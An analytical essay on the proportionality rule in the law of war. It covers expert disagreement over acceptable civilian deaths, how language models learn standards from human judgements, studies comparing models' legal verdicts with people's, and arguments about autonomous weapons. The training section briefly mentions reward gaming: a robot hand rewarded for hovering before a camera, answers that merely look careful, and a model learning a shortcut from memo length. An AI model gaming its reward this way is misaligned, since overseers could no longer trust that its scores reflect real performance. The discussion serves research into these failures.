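Two officers may give different ceilings for the headquarters because they assume different facts. One may think that destroying it would end the war within a week, while the other may think that B's generals would move to a bunker and carry on. According to the scenario, nobody could predict exactly how the attack would affect the war. In a response to the study, the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer names differing estimates of the military advantage as one cause of the disagreement.

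People can also be inconsistent. An officer might set the limit at 50 on Monday and 80 on Thursday without learning anything new or changing his mind about what matters. Statman and colleagues tested for a related weakness by varying details that should make no difference. They changed the order of the two targets, described the attack as past or future, and told some participants that it would kill, or had killed, about 30 civilians before asking for their own limit. They report that at least one of these details influenced the academics and the public, although the statistical evidence is fairly weak. They found no such effect among the officers, who still disagreed widely, so these biases cannot explain much of the officers' disagreement. They did not ask anyone the same question twice, which would have tested inconsistency more directly.

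People may agree on the facts and answer consistently but still value lives and military gains differently. Kremnitzer describes moral intuitions that range from opposing any killing of civilians to accepting any number of deaths if the advantage is great enough. He also attributes some disagreement to the vagueness of the rule. Two people with similar values may give different answers if one considers harm "excessive" as soon as it outweighs the advantage and the other only when it does so by a wide margin.

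Researchers cannot tell from a single ceiling which cause explains it. In the formula from the previous section, the ceiling is kA, which combines a forecast of the advantage (A) with a value judgement (k). In an invented example, one officer puts A at 10 and k at 3, and another puts A at 3 and k at 10. Both give a ceiling of 30, although they disagree about the facts and about the value of a life. A third officer, who puts both at 10, gives a ceiling of 100. To separate the causes, researchers could fix the advantage by telling everyone that the attack would save exactly 40 soldiers, and repeat the question a month later to measure inconsistency. Most of the remaining disagreement would then be about values or the meaning of "excessive".

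*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, reports an earlier experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their judgements changed with the facts that ought to matter.

### What information and averaging can fix

How much better information would help depends on how large each cause is. As an illustration, suppose that the three causes act independently and add up to give each officer's answer. Statisticians measure spread by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. Say that it is 30 deaths for differences about the facts, 40 for inconsistency and 120 for differences in values. Independent spreads combine through their squares, so the total is

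√(30² + 40² + 120²) = 130

If intelligence officers settled every factual question and everyone became perfectly consistent, the spread would fall only from 130 to 120. If the figures for facts and values were swapped, settling the facts alone would reduce it from 130 to 50. Nobody has measured how much facts, values and inconsistency each contribute to disagreement about proportionality, but whether an army should spend its money on better intelligence or on debating its values depends on the answer.

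Averaging reduces random inconsistency. The average of 16 independent answers from one officer would have a quarter of the random error of a single answer, or 10 instead of 40 in this example. Averaging can also help when several people estimate a fact, such as the number of residents in the apartment block, as long as their mistakes are independent and are not all too high or all too low.

Averaging people's values also gives a number, but there is no fact, such as a count of residents, to check it against. If half the officers on a panel would accept 50 deaths and the other half 200, their average is 125, an answer none of them gave. A larger panel with the same mixture would give 125 more reliably. A panel with more of the second group would give a higher number, so whoever chooses the members influences the result.

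The type of average also matters. In the experiment by Statman and colleagues, the officers' median ceiling for the headquarters was 50 deaths, but the mean was 11,448 because a few people had written enormous numbers. Their mean for the small air base was even higher, at 30,888. A machine trained to match the mean would therefore permit far more deaths for the air base than for the headquarters, which was the more important target.

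In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller (2026) examines how a community could combine its members' views when each member accepts a range. Suppose three jurors are asked which speeds are reasonable on a road. One accepts 10 to 60 km/h, another 20 to 30, and the third 40 to 50. If they vote on each speed separately, majorities accept 25 and 45 but not 35, which would make an absurd speed law. Miller avoids this by combining the lower limits and the upper limits separately. Taking the median of each gives 20 to 50. Taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit gives 10 to 60, which permits any speed that at least one juror accepts.

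Proportionality avoids the absurd result because anyone who would accept 50 deaths for a target would also accept 20. But someone still has to choose which ceiling to use, such as the median or the highest. Miller's analysis gives a reason to prefer the median to the mean, which is that an officer who wants a higher limit can raise the mean, but not the median, as far as he likes by exaggerating.

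### An empty standard or a wide one?

One reading of the experiment is that "excessive" has no definite meaning outside extreme cases. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that they had hoped experts would supply the coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said. Statman and colleagues argue that if experts cannot reach reasonable agreement, nobody can credit them with knowledge of the subject. In a philosophical follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), three members of the team also doubt that such experts can give practical guidance, and turn to virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character.

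The other reading is that the law permits a range of answers and forbids only what lies outside it. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan themselves allow for this, saying that experts do agree when the expected harm is very small or very large compared with the advantage, and that the states that wrote "excessive" may have had only such extremes in mind. The international lawyer Amichai Cohen, who also responded to the study, reports a view that the drafters chose a vague word on purpose. On that view, civilians get most of their protection from the duties to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. Cohen says in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of a disproportionate attack, the attacker had also failed to take precautions.

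The second reading fits the results better, because the experts did not answer at random. Most avoided the extremes, and on average both the academics and the officers allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But their answers varied widely. At least a quarter of the American officers who gave a number for the headquarters would have accepted 950 deaths or more, so the death toll would have to be very high before they all called an attack excessive.

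A range of answers also doesn't show that people find the whole range permissible. An officer who says 30 might regard 200 as a reasonable colleague's opinion or as a war crime. If most officers would tolerate both answers, a machine could give either and stay within the human standard; otherwise, its answer would favor one side of a dispute. Researchers could find out by asking each participant which other answers they would accept, a question Miller's model assumes people can answer.

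Kremnitzer thinks people could narrow the range of their answers. He suggests they ask how many of their own civilians an enemy could justifiably kill for a similar military advantage, which might expose a bias towards their own side. He also suggests holding mock trials on different situations, because there are too few real judgments for guidance. These methods might bring people's values closer together, which neither averaging nor better intelligence can do.

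### Is a consistent machine an improvement?

If officers disagree this much, a machine that treats similar cases the same way may seem an obvious improvement. The lives of people in an apartment block should not depend on which officer is on duty, or on which number that officer happened to hear before deciding. A consistent error is also easier to find and correct. Once investigators discover that a program gives too little weight to civilian lives, engineers can change it for every future strike, whereas an army would have to retrain thousands of officers.

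This is a good argument against inconsistency, but much of the disagreement may come from values. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an army considers 100 attacks, each expected to kill 100 civilians for a similar advantage, and sends each one to a different officer. Half of the officers have a ceiling below 100 and half have one above it, so about 50 attacks go ahead and about 5,000 people die. A machine with a ceiling of 99 would stop all the attacks, while one with a ceiling of 101 would approve them all, and about 10,000 people would die. The machine is consistent in both cases, but a small difference in one contested number determines whether all the attacks go ahead or none do.

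Disagreement between officers can also alert an army to a problem. If one officer refuses an attack that others would approve, someone may review it, but if a program approves the attack, identical copies of it will too. Current language models already have some of this uniformity. Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers about reasonableness varied less than people's, and that the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

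Armies can impose a contested weighting without machines, as they do when they set casualty cut-offs. Nobody designed the differences between officers as a safeguard, and the people under the 50 attacks that went ahead gained nothing from the 50 refusals elsewhere. The objection is therefore to letting engineers or a training set determine the number that everyone will then follow, rather than to consistency itself.

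An army could set the machine's ceiling low enough that almost every officer would accept it. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan consider a similar policy of holding fire in doubtful cases, and point out that it can also cause moral harm, because an enemy that survives may attack civilians on the side that held fire. They suggest that states might adopt this policy when their existence is not at stake, but follow their own best judgement when it is.

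## Can a model learn a standard from human judgements?

Somebody has to choose a ceiling on deaths, even a cautious one. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to manage without such numbers. If a tenant asks a chatbot whether two hours' notice of a landlord's visit is reasonable, it will usually give a sensible answer, although its developers wrote no formula for reasonable notice. They trained the model with scores that depend on human texts and human verdicts, and those scores reward different things.

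### What the training rewards

Developers begin by training a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The text includes court judgments, legal textbooks and tenants' complaints, so to predict it well, the model has to learn how people use the word "reasonable". At this stage, developers score the model on how well it predicts the text. If most writers call two hours too short, the model will tend to give the same answer, whether or not they are right.

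Developers train a model on examples of good answers. An army could train one to judge proportionality by describing 5,000 attacks, asking officers to mark each one "excessive" or "not excessive", and adjusting the model until its answers match theirs. Engineers train a radar detector in the same way, but the officers' labels are opinions, so the model scores well by agreeing with the officers.

People often find it easier to compare answers than to write them, so developers also show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such choices they build a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the usual formula for the probability that a rater will prefer A is

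1/(1 + e^(b − a))

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. These scores predict what raters would prefer, so an answer that only looks careful may score as well as a careful one. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera was rewarded for the same reason.

Developers can replace some of the raters with a model that judges which of two answers better fits a set of written principles. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are public texts that set out how the companies want their models to behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution mostly explains values and relies on judgement, but it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, so it contains both standards and rules. A principle such as "do not help with attacks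 that would cause excessive civilian harm" still leaves "excessive" as open as the Protocol does. The judging model has to interpret the word using what it learned earlier, so its scores reward answers that fit its own interpretation of the text.

Finally, developers can write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, and have a model award the marks. A rubric for the radar strike might give two marks for estimating the casualties and two for considering a smaller missile, which a grader can check fairly easily. But if it also gives five marks for "weighs the harm properly", the grader has to make the evaluative judgement that the rubric was supposed to teach.

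Model graders can be reliable when they judge whether something occurred but doubtful when they score quality. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study using cases from the European Court of Human Rights, compared three model graders with three human annotators. The graders matched 96 to 98 per cent of the humans' labels for whether something occurred. When scoring quality from 1 to 5, the graders agreed with one another far more than the humans did. The graders' agreement was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But even GPT-5.5, the model whose ranking came closest to the humans', had a correlation of only 0.33 with it. A developer who saw the three graders agree might conclude that they were right, when they only shared a pattern that the humans did not.

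### Six experts out of ten

Suppose ten experts read about the strike on the radar, with its six expected deaths. Six call the harm excessive and four do not. (These figures, and the others in this example, are invented.)

If the engineers kept only the majority's answer, "excessive", training would push the model towards complete confidence in it, and the four dissenters would have no effect. The label may also depend on which ten experts the engineers asked. If 60 per cent of the whole profession would call the harm excessive, about one in six panels of ten would have a majority for the opposite answer, and one in five would be tied.

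Or the engineers could keep all ten answers. If the model gives "excessive" a probability of q, the usual training penalty for the ten labels is

−6 ln q − 4 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when 6/q = 4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6, so the model learns the split. Here 0.6 is the share of such experts who would call the harm "excessive", whereas a probability of 0.6 that the object in the yard is a radar concerns a fact that someone could check. The share doesn't measure how excessive the harm is, and it doesn't show whether the experts held firm opposing views or all found the case close.

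Neither label determines what the commander should do. Three armies could use the same model, with equal accuracy, and follow different rules. One might follow the majority and hold fire. Another might allow any attack that at least a third of experts would accept, so this attack would go ahead. The last might refer every attack to a person unless nine experts in ten agreed.

Training on comparisons can also make a divided opinion look unanimous. Suppose the same ten experts choose between an answer that calls the harm excessive and one that does not, and six prefer the first. Under the reward formula, that answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model trained only to earn the highest score would give that answer every time, however small the difference in scores.

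Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If the model was evenly split before this training, the best odds for "excessive" are

1.5^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the model says "excessive" 60 per cent of the time, like the experts. With β at 0.1 it says so 98 per cent of the time. An engineer might choose the lower value to make the chatbot more helpful in general, without thinking about proportionality at all.

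### Twenty-five questions about what is reasonable

Patel and colleagues tested how closely models' answers match those of ordinary people. Their 25 questions ask for quantities, such as how many weeks a defendant should wait for a criminal trial, or what share of its profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features. About half of the 500 people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal. The researchers asked each of 26 models from six companies the "reasonable" version of every question 20 times, and told the models to give a number without any reasoning.

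The models' answers broadly tracked the people's. On two questions, about delays to building projects and inappropriate comments at work, the researchers found no significant difference of any kind. But the overall pattern of answers differed on 23 questions, and the amount of variation differed on 20. On 19 questions, either the models or the people tended to give higher numbers.

With hundreds of answers to each question, even a modest difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference is more informative. One measure of size is the chance that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting a tie as half. At 50 per cent, neither group's answers tend to be higher. The figure was at least 80 per cent or at most 20 per cent on only four questions. It was 94 per cent for both lawyers' fees and the detention of immigrants, 82 per cent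 for the error in a used car's mileage, and 17 per cent for spending on car safety.

Some of the differences had a direction. These are the middle answers:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
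| Chance that a polluting company will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The models' answers favour the government on the first three and companies on the last three. Patel and colleagues say that no average or middle answer was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to accept when the models' answer was 90 days and the human answer was ten. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and the models may have reproduced that figure, which would be a simpler explanation than a bias towards the state. The researchers think the training text is unlikely to contain answers to their questions, but it probably contains something close to an answer for this one.

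The models' answers usually varied less than the people's. The models almost always said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering, which California law presumes is reasonable. At least half of their answers on the price of a demonstration permit were exactly $50, while half of the people's answers were at least $75 from the median human answer. One of the exceptions was the detention of immigrants, where the typical distance from the median answer was 60 days for the models and eight for the people.

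The 24-hour answer does not quite establish Patel and colleagues' claim that the models treat a standard as a rule, because the questions contain almost no facts. A landlord might reasonably give 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection and none if a burst pipe is flooding the flat below. A model that answers "24 hours" may still give a different answer when told about the burst pipe. To find out, researchers would have to describe several visits and see whether the answers changed.

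The study also found that the models' answers were more like those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over, and graduates. The researchers turned each group's 25 answers into a profile and measured how similar it was to the models' profile. The differences were small, at 0.10 standard deviations for gender, 0.20 for age, 0.22 for ethnicity and 0.25 for education. A random simulated pairing with a graduate would be closer than one with a non-graduate about 57 per cent of the time, and one with a man would be closer than one with a woman about 53 per cent of the time. All four differences were highly statistically significant, but the researchers calculated this from thousands of simulated pairings, and simulating more pairings makes almost any difference significant.

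There are other reasons for caution. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers did not know their participants' politics, and they did not design the questions to detect a bias towards governments or companies. The instruction to answer without reasoning also makes the task unlike a legal decision, though it may be quite like how people consult a chatbot.

### Changing one fact at a time

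In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether models respond to facts by running randomised trials with more than 10,000 simulated judgements and comparing the results with those of human participants. A language model can start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so he could present the same story thousands of times and change one detail. In a negligence case, for example, he told the model in some sessions that a precaution was common practice and in others that it was rare. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from that detail.

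When judging negligence, both people and models gave more weight to what others usually do than to whether the precaution was worth its cost. Economic textbooks recommend the opposite, so the models were probably not just repeating a textbook definition. Some models also reproduced an odd human tendency to see more consent after a lie about a material fact than after a lie about the essence of what someone agreed to.

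But the models often gave the same factors different weights than people did. That might matter little when a driver has ignored a red light in heavy rain, because every factor supports the same judgement. With the radar strike, two officers can consider the same six deaths and the same military advantage and disagree only about how much weight to give each. A model that had learned which facts matter, but not how much they matter to people, would be least reliable in cases like this.

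### GPT-4o as an appeal judge

Researchers can also vary a legally irrelevant fact. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that had been run on 31 American federal judges. The judges had decided an appeal in a simulated war crimes case, based on a real one at the Yugoslavia tribunal. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

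Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, and precedent had less effect on them. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried and failed to make it behave more like the judges, using prompts that included telling it to consider sympathy and asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they edited, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

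This makes it harder to claim that a language model has simply learned to predict judges. If GPT-4o could accurately forecast their behaviour, asking it to do so should have changed its answer. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner suggested a reason. Models learn the "official story" of the law from the reasons that judges publish, and those reasons may leave out what influenced the judges' decisions. An army that trained a model on its lawyers' written opinions could have the same problem, because the model might learn much more about how the army justifies its strikes than about how commanders choose them.

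In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran repeated with AI models an experiment that other researchers had run with 61 federal judges. A car accident had happened in one of two states, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In one version the judge's own state used a fairly strict rule to decide this, and in the other it used a looser standard. According to *AI jako soudce*, in the Czech magazine Computertrends, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 per cent, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50.

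The judges' score of 52 per cent does not show whether they used their discretion or became confused, because tossing a coin to choose between the two states would give the right answer about half the time. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but accept that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the freedom the standard allows. GPT-5's perfect score under the standard therefore means that it always matched the researchers' answer key. If the law leaves room for two answers, a key with only one will mark some legitimate judgements as mistakes.

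When there is no obvious correct answer, researchers sometimes use the average human answer instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional criminal cases, and uses the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. The models' sentences varied less than the judges'. As with the officers' ceilings, the average may be one that nobody chose, so a model could match it exactly and still give a sentence that every judge would think wrong.

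Posner and Saran think a judge's willingness to depart from a strict reading is a strength, because the strict reading sometimes produces a bad decision. They may be right, but their first experiment cannot show it. The defendant's sympathetic story did not lead the judges to a better legal answer, and a less appealing defendant might reasonably object to losing because their story was less sympathetic. If that objection is right, GPT-4o did what a good judge should do by ignoring the story. Whether its behaviour was rigid or fair depends on whether sympathy ought to matter in an appeal, a question of values that the data cannot settle.

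### Teaching a machine to be reasonable

None of these experiments involved judging a military strike, but their results give some support to people who want to teach AI through legal standards. Nay, who proposed giving AI systems a financial adviser's duty to the client instead of a formula, argues that such duties carry a great deal of context. No contract can list every situation, so courts have spent generations working out what loyalty requires in situations the contract doesn't cover. Nay tested models on thousands of labels built from American court opinions about these duties. OpenAI's latest model at the time got 78 per cent of them right, compared with 27 per cent for one from 2020.

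In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) urges researchers to make reasonable behaviour an explicit goal. Few disputes reach court, which suggests to her that people mostly agree on what is reasonable, though she concedes that the idea seems fuzzy to people in a quantitative field. She also thinks researchers pay too much attention to how many mistakes a model makes and too little to what kind they are, since people can anticipate and work around the mistakes a reasonable person might make.

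Rane warns that the reasonable person is not the average person. Average drivers occasionally text at the wheel, which a reasonable driver would not do. A car that simply copied human drivers would therefore learn some bad habits.

Rane also uses contract law to argue that a machine's hidden intentions may matter less than they seem to. In a 1907 American case, an employee, Embry, said he would leave unless the company renewed his contract. The president told him to "go ahead, you're all right", and later claimed that he had never meant to agree. The court held the company to what a reasonable listener would have understood. Rane expects the law to treat AI similarly, and mentions a Canadian airline that a tribunal held liable for false information from its chatbot.

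This argument works well for someone who has to comply with a standard. If a car always drives as a reasonable driver would, a pedestrian has little to complain about, however its software works. The argument works less well for someone who has to decide what the standard requires. A lawyer can advise a client by predicting how the judge will rule, but the judge needs grounds for her ruling, so she cannot settle the case by predicting it.

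*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes this objection to proposals to have language models interpret contracts and statutes. It argues that any person or computer can produce the words of an interpretation, but that something more must make those words a legitimate legal act, and supporters of these proposals have not yet explained what it is. Arbel partly agrees, saying that even a perfect prediction of how ordinary people would understand a situation would be only one part of a court's decision.

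There is also a practical danger that the model will learn a shortcut, as models often do. Suppose, to take an invented example, that headquarters usually attaches a long legal memo to the strikes it intends to approve. A model trained on past files could learn to associate long files with "not excessive" and predict the officers' judgements very well. It would then approve a clearly excessive strike if someone attached enough pages. Testing it on similar files would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut would work there too.

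### Tests that could separate prediction from judgement

One remedy is to make changes that nobody thinks should matter. Researchers could lengthen the file, swap the names of the two countries, or change whether the radar is described before or after the apartment block. If the model's verdict changes, it depends on something other than the reasons for the decision. Statman and colleagues made changes of this kind in their survey and found no effect on the officers' limits, so researchers can compare the model's results with human ones.

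Researchers should also change details that ought to affect the model's verdict. If a model calls six deaths excessive, it should also call seven excessive when everything else stays the same. If the attacker learns of a safe route around the radar, the number of deaths that the model accepts should fall. Researchers can run these checks without knowing the correct ceiling. The checks would catch a model whose verdicts are plausible individually but inconsistent with one another, although a model with terrible values could still pass.

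Another test uses rules that produce silly results. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an apartment where shoes are forbidden so that the floor stays clean. A visitor in brand new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but doesn't defeat its purpose. People consider both wording and purpose when they decide whether someone has broken a rule, so a model that looked only at the wording would answer differently. In this study too, the models' answers varied less than those of a comparable group of people. A military version of the test could use the ban on strikes within 300 metres of a dwelling, with an abandoned farmhouse as the only dwelling.

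Familiar cases are poor evidence because a model's training data may include them or discussions of them. The appeal that GPT-4o decided came from a real trial, and researchers had already published the human results. Better tests would use new situations in which the usual cues are misleading. One might describe a building that everyone calls "the hospital" but that has been empty for years, next to a warehouse where 300 people are sheltering. A model that relied on the word "hospital" would prioritize protecting the empty building over the warehouse.

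Researchers can also test the reasons that a model gives. Posner doubts that these reasons produce its decision, the University of Chicago Law School reports. If a model's stated reason for judging a strike excessive is that children are asleep in the block, researchers can change the case so that the children are in another town and ask again. An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the stated reason was false, since the harm to the other residents might be enough to make the strike excessive. But if the verdict never changes when researchers remove the stated reason, that reason probably didn't affect the decision. People also sometimes give reasons that didn't influence them, so researchers could usefully run the same test on officers.

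A very good predictor might pass all of these tests, because experienced officers mostly respond to the right facts and a model that predicts them closely will do so too. It differs most clearly from a system that follows the reasons for the standard when the people who supplied the labels were wrong. Suppose the officers had been more willing to accept deaths when the residents had foreign names. A perfect predictor would learn to do the same, while a system that followed the reasons for the standard would ignore the names and so score lower on agreement with the officers. Almost everyone would accept that names are irrelevant, so researchers could tell that the lower score was the better result. They could not tell which result was better in Posner and Saran's experiment, because people disagree about whether sympathy should count.

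## If a machine's verdicts matched ours, would anything be missing?

Suppose engineers eventually build a model that passes every test a critic could devise. An army gives it a thousand new strikes to judge, mixes its verdicts with those of the best commanders, and finds that experienced reviewers cannot tell them apart. Where good commanders would disagree, the model's answers fall within the range of theirs, and it performs as well in the field as it did in the test.

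Some objections to using the machine would disappear. Markus Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, argues that the demands of distinction and proportionality would allow autonomous weapons to be used lawfully "only in the rarest of circumstances", which would make them useless. Human Rights Watch called for a ban partly because it thought such weapons could not meet legal standards. Schmitt replied that if they cannot, they are already unlawful without a ban. A ban might still make the law easier to enforce, but someone who wants to forbid a weapon that complies with the law needs a different kind of objection.

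### Attacks that are lawful but unnecessary

*Programmed to Obey* (2025) opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. The law permits attacks on legitimate targets but doesn't require them.
2. People in war are safer because soldiers sometimes hold back when they could lawfully attack.
3. A machine that attacks whenever the law allows will not hold back.

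A sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy conscript who is bathing in a river, but might decide not to. An army that replaced its soldiers with machines would remove the protection this discretion gives, without breaking any rule.

The obvious reply is that the third premise describes only one design. Engineers could train a model on what commanders did instead of what they considered lawful, and it would learn to hold back about as often as commanders do. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* goes further and asks whether a future machine should refuse orders that are plainly unlawful, or even unethical.

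That reply is sound but incomplete, because an army has much more control over software than over its soldiers' consciences. Under an Israeli test quoted by Just Security, soldiers need not obey an order if its unlawfulness is "piercing the eye and revolting the heart". A model could learn to recognise such orders without feeling any revulsion. But the general who gives them might also be able to change what the model recognises in every unit overnight. Someone outside the chain of command would have to control what the model recognises to keep the protection against unlawful orders.

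### A duty to consider each case

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, base their objection on administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. In April 2016 Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, put the argument to a meeting of states in Geneva:

1. In most modern wars, an advanced army uses force among civilians whom no accountable government protects. It is therefore exercising executive power over individuals.
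2. Officials with such power must consider each case in its own circumstances and must not bind themselves in advance.
3. An autonomous weapon follows algorithms that people fixed in advance, and it cannot reflect on its own reasoning.

He concludes that using such a weapon is arbitrary even if the results are good. He defends the second premise by arguing that officials owe people the respect of considering their particular case, and that in a complicated world nobody can make good decisions for long without adjusting them. He also connects the premise to Article 57 of the Protocol, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians.

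The first premise doesn't fit every war. Lieblich accepts that lawyers once saw war as a struggle between whole peoples, and that the Lieber Code, the Union army's rules in the American Civil War, expected enemy citizens to suffer the hardships of war. His argument relies on the claim that most current wars are between states and armed groups. It is less persuasive for a war like the one between Russia and Ukraine, although he thinks even enemy soldiers are owed some discretion, since somebody has to notice when they are wounded or surrendering.

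The second premise seems too broad, because armies work through orders, which soldiers are meant to follow without reconsidering the whole question. A gunner told to fire on a grid reference exercises very little discretion. Supporters of the argument can reply that the duty falls on whoever directs the attack and can still call it off.

Lieblich argues that programmers cannot exercise the discretion beforehand, because deciding in advance is what he objects to. He also poses a dilemma for the commander who launches the weapon. If she cannot predict what it will do, she has not judged the attack, and if she can predict it exactly, the weapon is too simple to apply the law. The second claim seems too strong. She might be able to predict that a competent colleague would refuse to bomb a full school, but that would not make him too simple to apply the law.

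The third premise may already be out of date. Lieblich limits his conclusion to machines that lack human-like metacognition, the ability to think about one's own thinking. He was writing about weapons that follow predetermined patterns, whereas a language model can read the file on each strike and respond to a fact its developers didn't anticipate, such as a wedding party sheltering in the cellar.

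One of the cases he cites, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, suggests this might be enough. A British ministry refused to pay investment grants on items costing less than £25, and the company had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the policy because officials may follow a rule as long as they remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A model that changes its verdict when it receives a good new argument does something similar to listening, which a table of permitted distances cannot do.

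Researchers could also test whether a model can identify its own unreliable verdicts. Suppose it judges 1,000 strikes and marks 100 of its verdicts as doubtful. Reviewers with plenty of time then reject 50 of the 1,000. If the model had chosen the doubtful verdicts at random, they would include about five of the 50 rejected ones. If they include 40, the model is identifying its own unreliable verdicts. Lieblich objects to programming a weapon to freeze in difficult situations, because recognising a difficult situation itself takes discretion. If he is right, this result would be evidence that the model has some discretion.

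A flexible model could therefore satisfy the concern about the quality of decisions, but the concern about respect is harder to satisfy. Lieblich says that the victim is not considered but only "factored" into a process. Yet a model might take account of far more about the woman on the balcony than a hurried analyst would. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) cites reports that Israeli analysts often spent only 20 seconds on each person whom Lavender had marked, and mainly checked that the person was male. A machine might show more respect than those analysts did, if respect means attention to the details of someone's case. But no improvement to the model can supply respect if it means that one human being recognises another.

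### Standing to judge

A judge cannot settle a case by predicting her own ruling. Similarly, if software could predict juries perfectly and a court convicted a defendant on its prediction alone, he could complain that he never had a trial, even though twelve jurors would have convicted him.

Some critics make a similar claim about killing in war. They assume that a legal judgement is an act for which someone can be asked to give reasons, and that only people can perform such acts. On these assumptions, a machine's output is not a legal judgement, however accurate. The organisation Article 36 has argued that machines "do not make 'legal judgments'", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a bulletin on the Geneva talks. The subtitle of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2016) calls decisions to kill and destroy "a human responsibility". In a 2012 article that Lieblich quotes, the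 philosopher Peter Asaro describes the essence of due process as a right to question the rules and how they are applied, and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding".

But people in the path of an air strike don't get any of this from human commanders either. The residents of the apartment block, most of them asleep, cannot question the rule or appeal. Lieblich complains that critics who rely on dignity and due process have not explained why these ideas apply in war. He adds that if machines killed fewer civilians, the critics would have to prefer more civilian deaths simply because the alternative involved a machine.

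Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, defends human judgement in a different way. He argues that armies use technology to raise themselves above the enemy, through physical and moral distance, and above their own human failings, by mechanising judgement. Lawyers help them when they treat law as reducible in principle to an algorithm. He thinks people miss this both when they check whether new weapons comply with the rules and when they campaign for a ban. He wants a law of war that makes room for subjectivity, emotion and imagination, and for judgement by someone in the situation.

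Part of his case is about ability, and draws on an old philosophical criticism that AI's intelligence is impoverished and disembodied. A model that matched good commanders' verdicts in new situations would be strong evidence against this, at least for judging strikes. But matching verdicts would not affect his other argument, that war as a legal institution depends on the soldier's own sense of humanity, and that holding individuals criminally liable makes no sense without it.

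Another reason to doubt that law could consist of verdicts alone is that the verdicts change. A machine that perfectly matched the commanders of 1863 would have permitted hardships for enemy civilians that the Protocol now forbids. Engineers can retrain a model when commanders change their minds, but if machines made nearly all the decisions, few officers would have the experience of weighing lives that might lead them to do so. The model's own past verdicts might also become most of the available examples. An army could guard against this by having people continue to judge some strikes independently, so this is an argument only against handing over every judgement.

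### Whom could a prosecutor charge?

After a strike by a human commander, survivors can at least demand to know who thought the deaths acceptable. If the attack on the radar kills the six residents, as expected, and prosecutors consider the harm clearly excessive, they can investigate what the commander knew about the building, what he thought the radar was worth, and how he weighed that against the residents' lives. A court can reject his opinion of what was excessive, but it also needs proof of his state of mind to convict him.

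The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, which set out what prosecutors must prove, require that the accused knew the harm would be clearly excessive. A footnote adds that the accused must have made that value judgement, which a court assesses on the information available to him at the time. Lawyers disagree about whether this excuses a commander who never considered whether the harm would be excessive.

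That makes a machine's verdict awkward for the prosecution. The argument that nobody would be responsible goes as follows:

1. To blame a person for an excessive attack is to blame them for how they weighed the harm.
2. If a machine did the weighing, no person did it.
3. A machine cannot be blamed.

The second premise is the weakest. A commander who reads that six people will probably die, and then approves the strike because the software rates it "not excessive", has adopted the software's verdict. If his legal adviser had given him the same answer, few people would say that only the adviser had decided.

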